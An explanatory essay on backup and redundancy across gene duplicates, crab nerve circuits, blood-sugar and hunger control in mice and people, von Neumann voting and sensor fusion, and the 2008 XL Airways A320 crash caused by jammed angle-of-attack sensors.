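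The age of a duplicate matters in mice too. Early comparisons found that about 46% of duplicates and 47% of singletons were essential, which seemed to rule out backup. But Gu and a co-author noticed that laboratories had mostly studied old duplicates. Those less than 100 million years old made up 19.6% of duplicates in the genome but only 1.4% of those tested. Correcting for age lowered the estimate to 41.7% for all duplicates, and to about 24% for those up to 300 million years old. The correction assumes that untested genes behave like tested ones of the same age, and very few of the youngest had been tested.

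Experiments on human cancer cells support the idea of backup more directly. *Proteomic compensation by paralogs preserves protein interaction networks after gene loss* reviews cases in which the cells often survived the loss of either duplicate but died without both. Other duplicates make a cell more fragile. According to *PARPAL*, a paper on the proteins of duplicated yeast genes, some of these proteins compensate for a lost partner while others cannot work without it, which can happen when the two have to join together. *Evolution of binding preferences among whole-genome duplicated transcription factors* covers 55 yeast proteins that switch genes on or off. When researchers deleted a protein's duplicate, two of the 55 stopped binding DNA altogether and two more stopped binding their partner's targets. There was only minor compensation for the lost duplicates. A second gene of similar sequence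 may therefore act as a backup, do a separate job, or make the cell more vulnerable to damage.

### A rhythm with many recipes

The stomatogastric ganglion is a small cluster of nerve cells that controls the muscles of a crab's stomach. It keeps working when removed and placed in a dish of salt water, so its output is easy to record. One of its outputs, the pyloric rhythm, drives the part of the stomach that filters food. Each cycle lasts roughly one or two seconds and has three phases. First, a group of pacemaker cells fires a burst of electrical impulses and silences the rest of the circuit. When the burst ends, the lateral pyloric neuron fires, followed by the pyloric constrictor neurons.

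The timing depends on the cells' ion channels, which are pores that let particular charged atoms through the membrane. A conductance measures how readily current flows through all of a cell's channels of one type. Different types have overlapping effects. For instance, several kinds of potassium channel can help end a burst, so more of one may make up for less of another.

In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell pyloric circuit, varying the cells' conductances and the strengths of their connections. Very different combinations produced almost the same rhythm. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports that many of the quantities important to the circuit also differ two- to sixfold among real crabs, and suggests that each animal has found its own "good enough" solution.

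That suggestion combines measurements from animals with results from simulations. The simulations show that the exact values matter, because many combinations fail, whereas the measurements alone could mean that the values hardly matter. Onasch and Gjorgjieva (2020) show the same for a simpler circuit of two cells that take turns firing in *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability*. They made 750 model cells with randomly chosen conductances and tried to connect every possible pair. About half the pairs could produce the required rhythm with some choice of connection strengths, and the rest could not.

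### Heat and acid

If crabs produce the same rhythm in different ways, the differences may show up under stress. Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018) tested this in *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly* by changing the pH of the fluid around stomatogastric ganglia taken from 15 crabs. They changed it by about half a unit every 15 minutes, from a normal 7.8 down to 5.5 or up to 10.4. The rhythm generally held from pH 6.1 to 8.8, a roughly 500-fold range in hydrogen ion concentration. This surprised them, because many ion channels are sensitive to pH within that range.

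Outside that range, the animals differed. Many ganglia kept a strong rhythm even at the extremes, while others weakened or fell silent. Of two that failed in strong acid, one became slow and weak in strong alkali and the other kept its full rhythm. The ganglia failed in similar stages. Bursts usually lost impulses first, then some cells dropped out, then the whole circuit went quiet, and recovery followed the reverse order. The ganglia varied most in how much stress they could take. Haley and colleagues think different conductances are the likely reason, but this remains an inference.

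Temperature experiments have given a similar result. Earlier studies of two other crab species had found normal rhythms from about 7 to 27°C. *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness* (Stein, Torres and colleagues, 2023) reports that the rhythms of two shore crab species survived over a range of more than 30°C. In the Asian shore crab, cold usually silenced the lateral pyloric neuron first. Heat had less predictable effects. Depending on the animal, the cells fired irregular bursts, fired continuously or stopped.

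The models support the proposed explanation. Onasch and Gjorgjieva selected 7,690 of their two-cell circuits, all with similar output, and raised or lowered one conductance at a time. The same change barely affected some circuits and badly disrupted others, so a circuit's normal behaviour poorly predicted whether it would survive damage.

### A varied population and an individual's backup

Each crab's nerve circuit uses only one of many possible solutions at a time. The variety is spread across the population, so it does not by itself show that any one crab is protected from damage.

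Suppose there are ten equally likely kinds of environmental shock and ten kinds of circuit, each of which fails under a different shock. If all the crabs have the same circuit, there is a one in ten chance that the next shock stops every crab. If the ten circuits are equally common, any shock stops a tenth of the crabs and the population survives. Variety therefore removes the chance of losing all the crabs at once, but each crab's own risk is one in ten in both cases. To lower that risk, a crab would need two different kinds of circuit, each able to run the stomach alone, because none of the ten shocks would disable both.

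The population would not be protected against a poison that blocked sodium channels. All the real circuits use these channels to fire impulses, so the poison would stop them all from firing, whatever the balance of their other conductances.

The yeast experiments test whether individual cells can survive the loss of a gene. The cells in a deletion strain have nearly the same genes and all lack the same one, so variety among them can't explain why they grow. Anything that makes up for the missing gene must be inside each cell. Synthetic lethality also tests individual cells, because both deletions are in the same cell.

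The two- to sixfold differences between crabs, and the different points at which their rhythms fail, are evidence of variety in the population. Each crab also has a wide working range, but this need not come from a backup. Its rhythm could survive warming if changes in the currents that excite the cells roughly balance changes in the currents that quiet them. Clockmakers similarly kept a pendulum's length steady in hot and cold weather without a spare part, by combining metals whose expansions cancelled out.

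Crabs may also be able to change their solution. Stein and colleagues kept some crabs in warmer water for at least two months, and their rhythms then failed at a higher temperature than those of crabs kept cooler. The warm-kept Asian shore crabs also tolerated cold less well. An adjustment on that timescale could help a crab through a warm season, but it would be too slow to act as a backup, which has to be ready when a part fails.

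The best evidence for several routes inside one circuit comes from a simulation. For *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, Alonso and Marder (2020) built 36 models of the pyloric circuit, each with 31 conductances, and searched for sets of temperature sensitivities that would preserve the rhythm from 10 to 25°C. They found several for every model. The currents' roles changed as a model warmed. In one model, a fast potassium current contributed less at the end of each burst as the temperature rose, and a calcium-activated potassium current took over. Structurally different channels therefore did the same job in the same cell at different temperatures.

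That is degeneracy within an individual, but a current that takes over in the heat may be unable to do so in the cold. When Alonso and Marder deleted a current from their models, the result could depend on the temperature. To find out whether a real crab has a working backup, an experimenter would have to block the same current in the same animal at several temperatures and see at which ones the rhythm survives.

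## Backup signals in the control of blood sugar and eating

Type 1 diabetes weakens the body's defences against low blood sugar one after another, so doctors can see what happens as a living control system loses its backups. Researchers can't remove parts of a patient's hunger circuits, but in mice they have removed either the chemical messengers that drive eating or the nerve cells that release them.

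### Four defences against low blood sugar

Low blood sugar, or hypoglycaemia, is dangerous mainly because the brain needs a steady supply of glucose. The brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses about 25% of the body's glucose, and it stores very little (Rooijackers, Wiegers and colleagues, *Brain glucose metabolism during hypoglycemia in type 1 diabetes*, 2015). Without enough glucose, a person becomes confused and may have a seizure or fall into a coma.

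The body's quickest protection against low blood sugar is to stop releasing insulin. This hormone, made by the beta cells of the pancreas, causes muscle and fat to take up glucose and limits how much the liver releases. Hoffman, D'Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Pharmacologic inhibition of somatostatin receptor 2 to restore glucagon counterregulation in diabetes*, report that insulin release stops when blood glucose falls to about 4.4–4.7 millimoles per litre (mmol/L), which is still in the normal range. In healthy people, this response almost always prevents true hypoglycaemia.

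If glucose keeps falling, neighbouring alpha cells release the hormone glucagon at 3.6–3.9 mmol/L. Glucagon makes the liver break down its store of glycogen, a starch-like substance, and build new glucose. Adrenaline rises at about the same glucose level and has the same effects on the liver. At slightly lower levels, the person starts to sweat, tremble and feel hungry, which gives them a reason to eat. Hoffman and colleagues place the typical onset of symptoms below 3.0 mmol/L and of impaired thinking below 2.8, so a small further fall can take away the judgement needed to act on the warning.

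Growth hormone also rises, but it takes hours to work, so it is little use in a sudden episode. It helps in a long one. After 12 hours of continuous insulin, patients who lack growth hormone had lower glucose than other people (Hölzen, Schultes and colleagues, 2024, *Hypoglycemia Unawareness*).

Medical papers, including *The importance of hypoglycemia in diabetic patients* (Shafiee, Mohajeri-Tehrani and colleagues, 2012), call these defences redundant. They are degenerate in the biologists' sense, because they raise blood sugar in different ways and have partly different weaknesses. Alcohol, for example, reduces the liver's production of new glucose. This weakens the effects of glucagon and adrenaline, which both rely on the liver, but a sugary drink still raises blood sugar.

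### What type 1 diabetes removes

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the beta cells, and patients have to inject insulin. An injected dose keeps working however low their glucose falls, so the body can no longer protect itself by cutting off the insulin supply.

The glucagon response to low blood sugar usually disappears too, within months of diagnosis. The alpha cells survive and still release glucagon after a meal, but they seem to have lost a signal from neighbouring beta cells. Hoffman and colleagues favour an explanation involving a third kind of pancreatic cell, the delta cell, which makes somatostatin, a hormone that suppresses glucagon. Beta cells connect electrically to delta cells and silence them when glucose is low. Without beta cells, the delta cells may keep releasing somatostatin when the body needs glucagon.

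Some of the evidence comes from mice with failing beta cells. Blocking a somatostatin receptor in their pancreatic tissue raised glucagon release by 143% at low glucose, compared with 13% in tissue from normal mice. The human evidence is much more limited, as the drug was tested in tissue from only three people with type 2 diabetes and worked in two. Whatever the exact mechanism, losing one type of cell disables two defences that appear separate.

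Patients can usually live with this because adrenaline and warning symptoms remain. Rooijackers and colleagues estimate that people with type 1 diabetes average two mild episodes with symptoms a week and one episode a year severe enough that they need someone else's help. That is about 100 mild episodes for every severe one.

The danger is much greater when the adrenaline response weakens as well. Shafiee and colleagues report that under strict treatment, which aims to keep blood sugar close to normal, patients with no glucagon response and a weakened adrenaline response have at least 25 times the risk of severe hypoglycaemia of patients whose adrenaline response is normal. Since most people with type 1 diabetes have already lost the glucagon response, the figure mainly measures how much adrenaline matters once glucagon is gone. It may not apply to a healthy person with a weak adrenaline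 response, who could still cut off insulin and release glucagon.

### When low blood sugar weakens its own defences

Recent low blood sugar is usually what weakens the adrenaline response. After an episode, glucose must fall further before the adrenal glands release adrenaline, and they release less of it. The warning symptoms fade in the same way. Doctors call this hypoglycaemia-associated autonomic failure, after the autonomic nervous system, which controls sweating, heart rate and other automatic functions. Despite the name, the nerves themselves are usually undamaged.

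*Awakening from Sleep and Hypoglycemia in Type 1 Diabetes Mellitus* (Gabriely and Shamoon, 2007) points out that experimenters have produced the same weakening of defences in people without diabetes. Healthy people, however, have other defences to fall back on. In someone with type 1 diabetes, one episode of low blood sugar makes the next one harder to notice and correct, so that one may be more severe and weaken the defences further.

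This is a common-mode failure because the adrenal glands can still make adrenaline and the sweat glands can still sweat, but both responses depend on the brain detecting low glucose. There are glucose sensors in the gut, the mouth, a large vein leading to the liver and several parts of the brain, but many of their signals pass through one small region of the hypothalamus, the ventromedial nucleus. Rooijackers and colleagues describe animal experiments in which supplying glucose to this region alone disrupted the hormone response, even though the rest of the body was short of glucose. Depriving only this region of glucose triggered the response when blood sugar was normal.

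Researchers are still unsure how earlier episodes of hypoglycaemia alter glucose sensing. One possible explanation involves GABA, a chemical that nerve cells use to inhibit one another. GABA levels in the ventromedial nucleus normally drop during hypoglycaemia, which helps to release the hormones that raise blood sugar. According to Hölzen and colleagues, repeated episodes raise GABA levels there and prevent the drop.

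Recovery is another reason to suspect a shared cause. When patients strictly avoid low blood sugar, both the symptoms and the adrenaline response improve, though neither is treated separately. Hölzen and colleagues report that two to three weeks can be enough to restore a healthy threshold for symptoms. Rooijackers and colleagues give a range of several weeks to months and add that symptoms recover sooner and more fully than hormones. The two responses evidently depend on some different things, but they share enough to fail together.

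The change may also be an adaptation that protects brain cells when glucose is scarce. Rodents that had repeated moderate episodes suffered less brain damage in a later severe one, and patients who no longer notice low blood sugar do not appear to die at a higher rate than other patients. However, impaired awareness raises the risk of a severe episode at least sixfold.

Sleep weakens the same defences, even in healthy people. Gabriely and Shamoon discuss an experiment in which Bernd Schultes and colleagues used insulin to lower the blood glucose of 16 patients with type 1 diabetes and 16 healthy people to about 2.2 mmol/L while they slept. Ten of the healthy people woke, but only one patient did. Adrenaline rose in everyone who woke, though the experiment could not show whether the hormone woke them.

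Sleep may even help the failure develop. In an experiment that Hölzen and colleagues describe, volunteers had two episodes of low blood sugar, then a third after a night of either normal sleep or none. The hormone response to the third episode was weaker after normal sleep but not after the sleepless night, perhaps because the brain needed sleep to learn from the earlier episodes.

A glucose monitor with an alarm is a useful backup here because it detects the problem without relying on the brain, but somebody still has to wake up and eat. Hoffman and colleagues note that continuous monitors have not eliminated dangerous episodes.

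### Removing the hunger signals

The brain has a small group of cells that drive eating. A mouse has only about 1,000 of them, in a part of the hypothalamus called the arcuate nucleus. Biologists call them AgRP neurons after agouti-related protein, one of three messengers they release. The others are neuropeptide Y (NPY) and GABA. Injecting either AgRP or NPY into a rodent's brain makes the animal eat a great deal.

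It was therefore surprising that mice bred without these two substances ate almost normally. Cassidy and Tong (2017), in *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity*, describe mice lacking AgRP, or both AgRP and NPY, that behaved normally both when food was plentiful and after starvation. They were slightly leaner only in old age. One likely reason is that their AgRP neurons were alive and could still release GABA. Méquinion, Foldi and Andrews (2020), in *The Ghrelin-AgRP Neuron Nexus in Anorexia Nervosa*, report that activating these neurons in mice without normal NPY and GABA signalling still increased eating, but after a delay. The three messengers are a good example of degeneracy because they overlap in function and act at different speeds, although they all come from the same cells.

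*NPY/AgRP Neurons Are Essential for Feeding in Adult Mice* (Luquet, Perez and colleagues, 2005) used diphtheria toxin to test whether mice need the cells themselves. Mouse cells are fairly resistant to the toxin because their version of its receptor binds it poorly. The researchers gave mice the human receptor only in AgRP neurons, so an injection would kill those neurons and spare the rest of the brain.

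Injecting one-day-old pups destroyed about 85% of the neurons. The pups grew up only about 11% lighter than controls, and at nine weeks they ate as much as controls, even after a 12-hour fast. Adults, in contrast, were eating less than a fifth of their normal amount within five days of the first of two injections, and had lost about 20% of their weight. They drank more water, so they could still reach the spout and lick. Feeding them by tube kept them alive.

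Luquet and colleagues gave 15 of these mice a second dose of toxin in adulthood. It should have stopped them eating if they had coped as pups because a few AgRP neurons survived and worked harder, or because new ones grew. Ten survived, so most had apparently developed a way to eat without AgRP neurons. The other five probably still depended on the few they had left.

Gropp, Shanabrough and colleagues (2005), in *Agouti-related peptide–expressing neurons are mandatory for feeding*, also found that destroying the neurons in adult mice quickly reduced eating. Luquet and colleagues noted that this study did not report starvation, and suggested that fewer neurons had died or that they had died more gradually.

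Xu, Kaelin and colleagues (2005), in *Effects of Hypothalamic Neurodegeneration on Energy Balance*, killed the neurons much more slowly. They deleted a gene needed by mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy. The deletion happened a few weeks after birth, but the neurons still looked normal at four months and had mostly disappeared by seven. These mice weighed almost the same as controls, although the females had less fat. After a 48-hour fast, they ate enough to regain their lost weight within a day. Xu and colleagues' possible explanations for the mild result included a few surviving neurons, differences in the mice's genetic background, and compensation while the neurons were dying.

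### Compensation that takes time

Adult mice, like newborns, can apparently compensate for the loss of AgRP neurons if they survive long enough. Xu and colleagues' mice were adults when most of these neurons disappeared, and Cansell, Denis and colleagues (2012), in *Arcuate AgRP neurons and the regulation of energy balance*, report that other adult mice also learned to eat without them. AgRP neurons normally use GABA to restrain the parabrachial nucleus, a brainstem relay that suppresses appetite. When the neurons die suddenly, this nucleus becomes overactive and the mouse stops eating. Replacing the missing GABA signal there with a drug prevented starvation. *Reciprocal control of obesity and anxiety–depressive disorder* describes a related experiment in which the AgRP neurons of adult mice abruptly lost the ability to make GABA but stayed alive. The mice temporarily ate less and lost weight.

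A young brain may still have an advantage. Some of the AgRP neurons' connections don't form until about a week after birth, so a pup that loses the cells can build its feeding circuits without them. Luquet and colleagues concluded that the neurons become essential sometime between 8 and 45 days of age.

A later study cast doubt on the starvation result. The laboratories of Qingchun Tong and Cheng Zhan destroyed nearly all the AgRP neurons in adult mice, one with low doses of diphtheria toxin and the other with a gene that makes cells self-destruct. As Fadelli reports in *AgRP neurons in the hypothalamus may not be essential for maintaining body* (2023), the mice ate normally and kept their weight, though they ate less than usual after a fast. High doses of the toxin made even normal mice lose weight, and some died. Zhan concluded that poisoning may have caused the earlier starvation. Tong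 had restated the older finding in the 2017 review with Cassidy.

Poisoning probably isn't the whole explanation. Luquet and colleagues gave their control mice the same doses, and although a few died after injections into the abdomen, those injected in the muscle kept their weight. General poisoning also makes it hard to explain why a GABA-like drug in one part of the brainstem would rescue a mouse. But two quite different methods gave the same result in 2023, which is hard to dismiss. Researchers still disagree, and *The mitigation of activity-based anorexia by obese adipose tissue transplant* (2026) treats the loss of these neurons in adults as fatal.

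| What the mice lost | When | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgRP and NPY, but not the neurons | Before birth | Almost normal eating | Cassidy and Tong |
| Most AgRP neurons | Just after birth | Normal eating, slightly lower weight | Luquet and colleagues |
| Most AgRP neurons | Adulthood, within days | Eating almost stopped | Luquet and colleagues |
| Most AgRP neurons | Adulthood, over months | Almost normal weight, normal eating after a fast | Xu and colleagues |
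| Nearly all AgRP neurons | Adulthood | Normal everyday eating, less after a fast | Fadelli |

An animal that is healthy months after losing a part is only weak evidence that it had a backup when the part failed, because its body may have adjusted since then. Animals bred without a gene have had their whole development to adjust, so they show what a body can build without that gene, which may be more than a normal animal keeps in reserve.

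Test conditions also matter. The mice in the 2023 study seemed fine when food was always available, and the loss showed only when they had to make up for a fast. Wild mice have to do that far more often than laboratory mice with a constant supply of food.

### Fullness at different speeds

The signals that reduce hunger arrive at very different times. Méquinion and colleagues describe recordings from hungry mice in which AgRP neurons quietened within seconds of food appearing, before the mice ate any. If the researchers took the food away, the neurons soon became active again. Once a mouse eats, its stomach stretches, and nutrients and gut hormones keep the neurons quiet for longer, about half an hour in these experiments. Leptin, a hormone from fat tissue, affects them over hours to days.

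These signals fail in different ways. Seeing food predicts a meal but does not guarantee one. A stomach full of water stretches much like one full of soup. Gut hormones respond to what the animal has eaten, but they fade after the meal and so carry little information about last week's eating. Leptin reflects stored fat, so it can reveal a daily surplus too small to notice at any single meal. Having all of them helps protect the animal from being misled by any one signal for long.

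Leptin, stomach stretch and gut hormones are poor substitutes for one another. Leptin changes too slowly to end a meal, and a stretched stomach can't keep weight steady over a year. Mice that cannot make leptin become obese even though they still have stomachs and gut hormones. By contrast, mice without AgRP and NPY eat almost normally. Signals that act at different speeds may therefore do different jobs, in which case neither is much of a backup for the other.

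Stretch and many gut signals also share part of their route, travelling mainly along the vagus nerve to the brainstem and then to the parabrachial nucleus. Damage to the nerve can therefore weaken several of them together. *Genetic identification of a neural circuit that suppresses appetite* (2013) links this nucleus to the loss of appetite caused by two fullness hormones, cholecystokinin and amylin, and by chemicals that mimic food poisoning and bacterial infection. *Functional and Neurochemical Identification of Ghrelin Receptor (GHSR)-Expressing Cells* reports that certain cells in the nucleus help to end meals and that AgRP neurons normally restrain these cells.

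This may be why the adult mice in the 2005 toxin experiments did not eat as they wasted away. Their emptying stomachs and shrinking fat stores should have made them hungrier by more than one route, but those signals were not enough to make them eat while the parabrachial nucleus was overactive.

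## Voting and sensor fusion: how copies are combined

A backup helps only if something acts on its output. In the starving mice, the remaining hunger signals had too little effect. In a machine, an engineer has to choose the rule that turns several outputs into one action. A hospital's standby generator needs only a switch, because a loss of mains power is obvious. Sensors are harder to combine, because a faulty one often keeps giving plausible readings.

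### Two out of three

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, which began as lectures and was printed in 1956, John von Neumann (1952) asked how to build a reliable machine from parts that each make occasional mistakes. He assumed that every part has the same small chance of giving the wrong output at each step, and showed that these mistakes accumulate. For example, a circuit can store a single yes or no by passing it repeatedly round a loop. If the chance of a mistake is 0.5% on each pass, the circuit has a 68% chance of holding the right answer after 100 passes and barely more than 50% after 500.

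Von Neumann's simplest remedy was to run three copies of the machine and accept whatever answer at least two of them gave. Suppose there are only two possible answers and each copy is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. All three are wrong with probability p³. Any particular pair is wrong while the remaining copy is right with probability p²(1 − p), and there are three such pairs. So

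P(majority wrong) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

| One copy wrong | Majority of three wrong |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0003% |
| 1% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 64.8% |

Voting greatly improves reliability when the copies are good, makes no difference when each is right 50% of the time, and reduces reliability when each is right less often, because copies that are usually wrong will usually agree on the wrong answer. The same arithmetic underlies Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about group decisions. According to Vox Publica's *Condorcet’s jury theorem and the truth on the web*, someone whose sources are right less than half the time would do better to pick one at random than to follow the majority.

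If three copies run without repair and each has a constant risk of failing permanently, the chance that a given copy has failed passes 50% at about 69% of its average life. After that, a single copy is more likely to be working than a majority of the three. The average life of the voting system is only five-sixths that of one copy, so triplication suits short missions and systems that are repaired regularly.

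Voting also gives less protection than the product rule suggests. If each of three copies fails independently once in 1,000 demands, all three fail together once in a billion, but two or more fail together about three times in a million. Voting needs two working copies because it identifies a wrong one only by comparing it with the others. One working generator out of three can still light a hospital, because everybody can see which ones have stopped.

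When three copies vote on a yes-or-no question, any two wrong copies give the same answer. If more answers are possible, two wrong copies may also disagree with each other, and the three-way split reveals that something has failed. *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces* (McAllister, Sun and Vouk, 1987) therefore distinguishes agreement from correctness in its model of voting among separately written programs.

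### The voter can fail too

Something has to count the votes, and it can go wrong like any other part. If the voter reports the opposite of the majority with probability ε, von Neumann's formula for the whole system becomes

P(output wrong) = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³).

If each copy is wrong 1% of the time and the voter is wrong 0.1% of the time, the output is wrong about 0.13% of the time. The voter causes most of those errors, so better copies would barely help. The voter is a single point of failure, meaning that its failure alone makes the whole system fail. If it errs at least one time in six, repeated stages of voting push the output's accuracy towards 50%, however accurate the copies were at the start.

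An engineer can triplicate the voters as well, but in von Neumann's construction this roughly triples the number of parts for every step in the calculation, so a calculation 160 steps long would need more than 10^76 parts. Von Neumann therefore proposed replacing each wire with a bundle of wires. A bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires are active and "no" if at most 7% are, so no single wire or part decides the answer. If each part errs 0.5% of the time, the chance of a malfunction is about 3% with 1,000 wires per bundle and about 3 in 10 billion with 10,000. If the parts err more than about 1.1% of the time, adding wires cannot reduce the risk below a certain level.

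This was impractical for the computers of the day. A machine with 2,500 vacuum tubes would have needed about 14,000 copies of everything to run for eight hours between errors. Warren McCulloch, an early theorist of nerve networks, recalls in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann disliked the result because it required neurons better than he could expect in a real brain.

The calculation also holds only if the parts fail independently. Von Neumann acknowledged that dependent failures would be much more realistic, but he made the simpler assumption. He did see that a circuit with loops could itself create dependence, because a mistake can return to the part that made it and keep going round. He therefore shuffled the wires between stages to spread mistakes across the bundle.

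A different problem arises when a faulty unit sends conflicting messages. Suppose computer A measures a speed and sends it to computers B and C, but a fault makes it send 200 to B and 150 to C. When B and C exchange the values they received, C has 150 from A and a report from B that A sent 200. C would have the same information if A were working correctly and B were misreporting, so it cannot tell which one is faulty. Adding a fourth computer solves this, because each receiver then has three versions of A's message to compare. Leslie Lamport and colleagues proved that a system needs at least 3f + 1 units to tolerate f faulty units that behave this way. With only 3f units, the same problem can occur among three groups of f units, with each group in the role of one computer.

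According to *Airbus crash/training flight*, a discussion on a pilots' forum (CONF iture, mm43 and infrequentflyer789, 2010), the requirement falls to 2f + 1 if units sign their messages digitally, so that none can alter what it passes on. The same number is enough for a simple majority vote when a faulty unit sends every recipient the same wrong answer, as a jammed sensor normally does.

### Combining measurements

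Two healthy sensors rarely give exactly the same reading, so a vote on measurements has to allow for small differences. Sensor fusion combines several sensors' readings into one estimate, and engineers can choose among several rules for doing this. If three sensors read 5.0, 5.2 and 14.0 degrees, their average is about 8.1, which is far from all three readings. The median, or middle reading, is 5.2. A rule that rejects outliers would discard 14.0 and average the other two, giving 5.1. The median and the rejection rule can both tolerate one sensor that is far off, but if 14.0 is correct, they ignore the only good reading.

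Sensors of unequal quality should be combined with a weighted average. If their errors are independent, the most precise average gives each sensor a weight proportional to 1 divided by the variance of its errors. (Variance is the average squared error, for a sensor with no constant bias.) If one thermometer's error variance is 1 and another's is 4, the better one gets 80% of the weight and the combined variance is 0.8, a modest improvement on the better thermometer alone. But the variances have to be estimated, and a program that estimates them from how much each reading fluctuates will give the most weight to a sensor that has jammed at one value.

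Shared errors limit what any amount of averaging can do. Three bathroom scales on a sloping floor may all read low, and their average will read low too. To put a number on this, suppose there are J sensors whose errors each have variance σ², and that the correlation between any two errors is ρ. A correlation of 0 means that the errors have no linear relationship, and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus a term for every ordered pair of sensors. There are J(J − 1) such pairs, each contributing ρσ². Dividing the sum by J to get the mean divides its variance by J²:

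variance of the mean = [Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²] / J² = σ²(1/J + ((J − 1)/J)ρ).

With independent errors, the variance would be σ²/J. The effective number is the number of independent sensors that would do as well as the correlated ones:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

| Sensors | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.82 | 1.33 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 1.07 |
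| 10 | 10 | 5.26 | 1.82 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.17 | 1.98 | 1.11 |

When sensor errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging three sensors is as accurate as averaging one and a half independent ones, and no number of them can do better than two independent sensors. In general, the limit is 1/ρ independent sensors, where ρ is the correlation, because averaging reduces the error specific to each sensor but not the error they share. The formula also applies to AI judges that tend to misgrade the same answers.

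This formula needs the correlation between the sensors' errors, which is easily confused with the correlation between their readings. Two excellent thermometers in the same room give highly correlated readings because both follow the temperature. Finding the correlation between their errors requires an independent measure of the true temperature. The formula also describes typical errors, which may be a poor guide to rare ones. For example, sensors whose everyday errors are almost unrelated can still freeze on the same day.

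### The XL Airways accident

On 27 November 2008 an Airbus A320 operated by XL Airways Germany left Perpignan, in southern France, on a flight to check its systems before returning to its owner, Air New Zealand. About an hour later it crashed into the Mediterranean, killing all seven people on board. Two of the aircraft's three angle-of-attack sensors had stopped moving during the cruise, according to *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, a summary by the French accident investigation agency, BEA.

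The angle of attack is roughly the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, air stops flowing smoothly over the wings and they lose much of their lift, which is called a stall. The A320 measures the angle with three small vanes on the fuselage that swing to line up with the airflow. Its computers use the measurements to prevent a stall by limiting how far the pilots can raise the nose and, if necessary, applying full thrust.

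According to Albright (2016), whose review reproduces much of the BEA's full report, workers rinsed dust off the aircraft three days before the flight without covering the sensors, and water got inside sensors 1 and 2. The aircraft heats the vanes in flight but not the inside of the sensor bodies. At about 32,000 feet the water froze, and within two minutes both vanes had jammed, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees (the Flight Safety Foundation gives 3.7 for sensor 2). Sensor 3 kept working, but the two jammed vanes were at normal angles for cruising, so nothing looked wrong.

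BFU's *Interim Report* (2015), the German investigators' report on a later incident involving an A321 (a longer A320), gives the clearest account of how the computers compare the three readings. It explains that the main flight-control computers check each reading against the average of all three and reject any that differs by more than a set amount. As long as sensors 1 and 2 both pass, the computers use only those two in further calculations, so sensor 3 can influence the stall protection only if one of the others fails the check.

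When two sensors have jammed at nearly the same value, this check is more likely to reject the working one. Suppose the aircraft slows down and sensor 3 correctly reads 16 degrees while the others stay at 4.2 and 3.8. The average is 8, so the correct reading is 8 degrees from the average, while the wrong ones are only about 4 degrees from it, and the correct reading will reach any limit first. In a passage quoted on the forum thread *Airbus crash/training flight*, the BEA describes a vote that rejects whichever source differs from the other two, and adds, "This vote is not apparent for the pilots." Whenever the rejection happened, it left the protections dependent on two sensors that could no longer register a change.

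The crew had to check that those protections worked. The captain slowed the aircraft at about 3,000 feet and waited for the computers to intervene, but they never did. The limit speeds on his display were too low to help, because the computers calculated them from the same jammed sensors. Sensor 3 still fed the stall warning, which sounded at 99 knots.

As the aircraft slowed, the automatic trim had already tilted the horizontal part of the tail as far as it would go in the nose-up direction. The captain responded to the warning by applying full thrust and pushing the stick forward, but the thrust also raised the nose. Rolling and pitching made the measured airspeeds diverge. This led the computers to reject all three air data units, which process the sensor readings, and the automatic trim stopped working (CONF iture and vilas, 2015). A message to trim by hand appeared, but nobody did so.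 The nose rose to 57 degrees, and the aircraft hit the sea about a minute after the first warning.

### The vote and the crew

The BEA's statement of the cause includes both the improvised check and the blocked sensors. Neither alone would probably have caused the accident that afternoon. The aircraft had flown for about 40 minutes with two blocked sensors and no apparent trouble, and if the sensors had been working, the protections should have prevented the stall.

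The crew made several decisions that left them dependent on the protections. Airbus's manual called for the check at 14,000 feet, where they would have had far more room to recover. The programme on board listed minimum speeds, but nobody read them out. The aircraft slowed through 107 knots, the minimum for the check, seven seconds before the stall warning. A crew watching for that number could have stopped the check in time without the angle-of-attack sensors. The three pilots were not test pilots, though, and the BEA found that the two flying the aircraft had no special training for such a flight.

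Forum contributors were divided over whether a warning that the sensors disagreed would have saved the crew. CONF iture was confident that nobody would test stall protection after seeing one, but others doubted it because the crew had missed other messages. One of these, "CHECK GW", was a request to check the aircraft's weight. It appeared because the weight calculated from the angle of attack did not match the weight calculated from the take-off figure and the fuel burned, so it was a real but very indirect clue to the jammed sensors. A contributor to the thread reports that both the German investigators and the BEA thought the crew could not have been expected to act on it.

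A plain disagreement warning seems the better choice. NigelOnDraft and vilas (2015) also quote the BEA on a manual check in an Airbus test manual, in which crews fly at a steady, reduced speed before the low-speed check, record all three vane angles and compare them with the aircraft's attitude. This comparison would probably have revealed the two vanes stuck at cruising angles.

The A321 incident in November 2014 showed that two faulty angle-of-attack sensors can endanger an ordinary passenger flight, although another forum contributor had argued in 2010 that they would have made no difference on one. Sensors 1 and 2 froze at about 4.5 degrees as the aircraft climbed out of Bilbao with 109 people on board. The angle at which stall protection begins gets smaller as an aircraft flies faster, and when it dropped to 4.2 degrees, the computers pushed the nose down as if a stall were near. The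 aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The captain stopped the descent by pulling the stick fully back, and then had to keep it more than halfway back to stay level. Meanwhile, the computers had rejected sensor 3, the only correct one.

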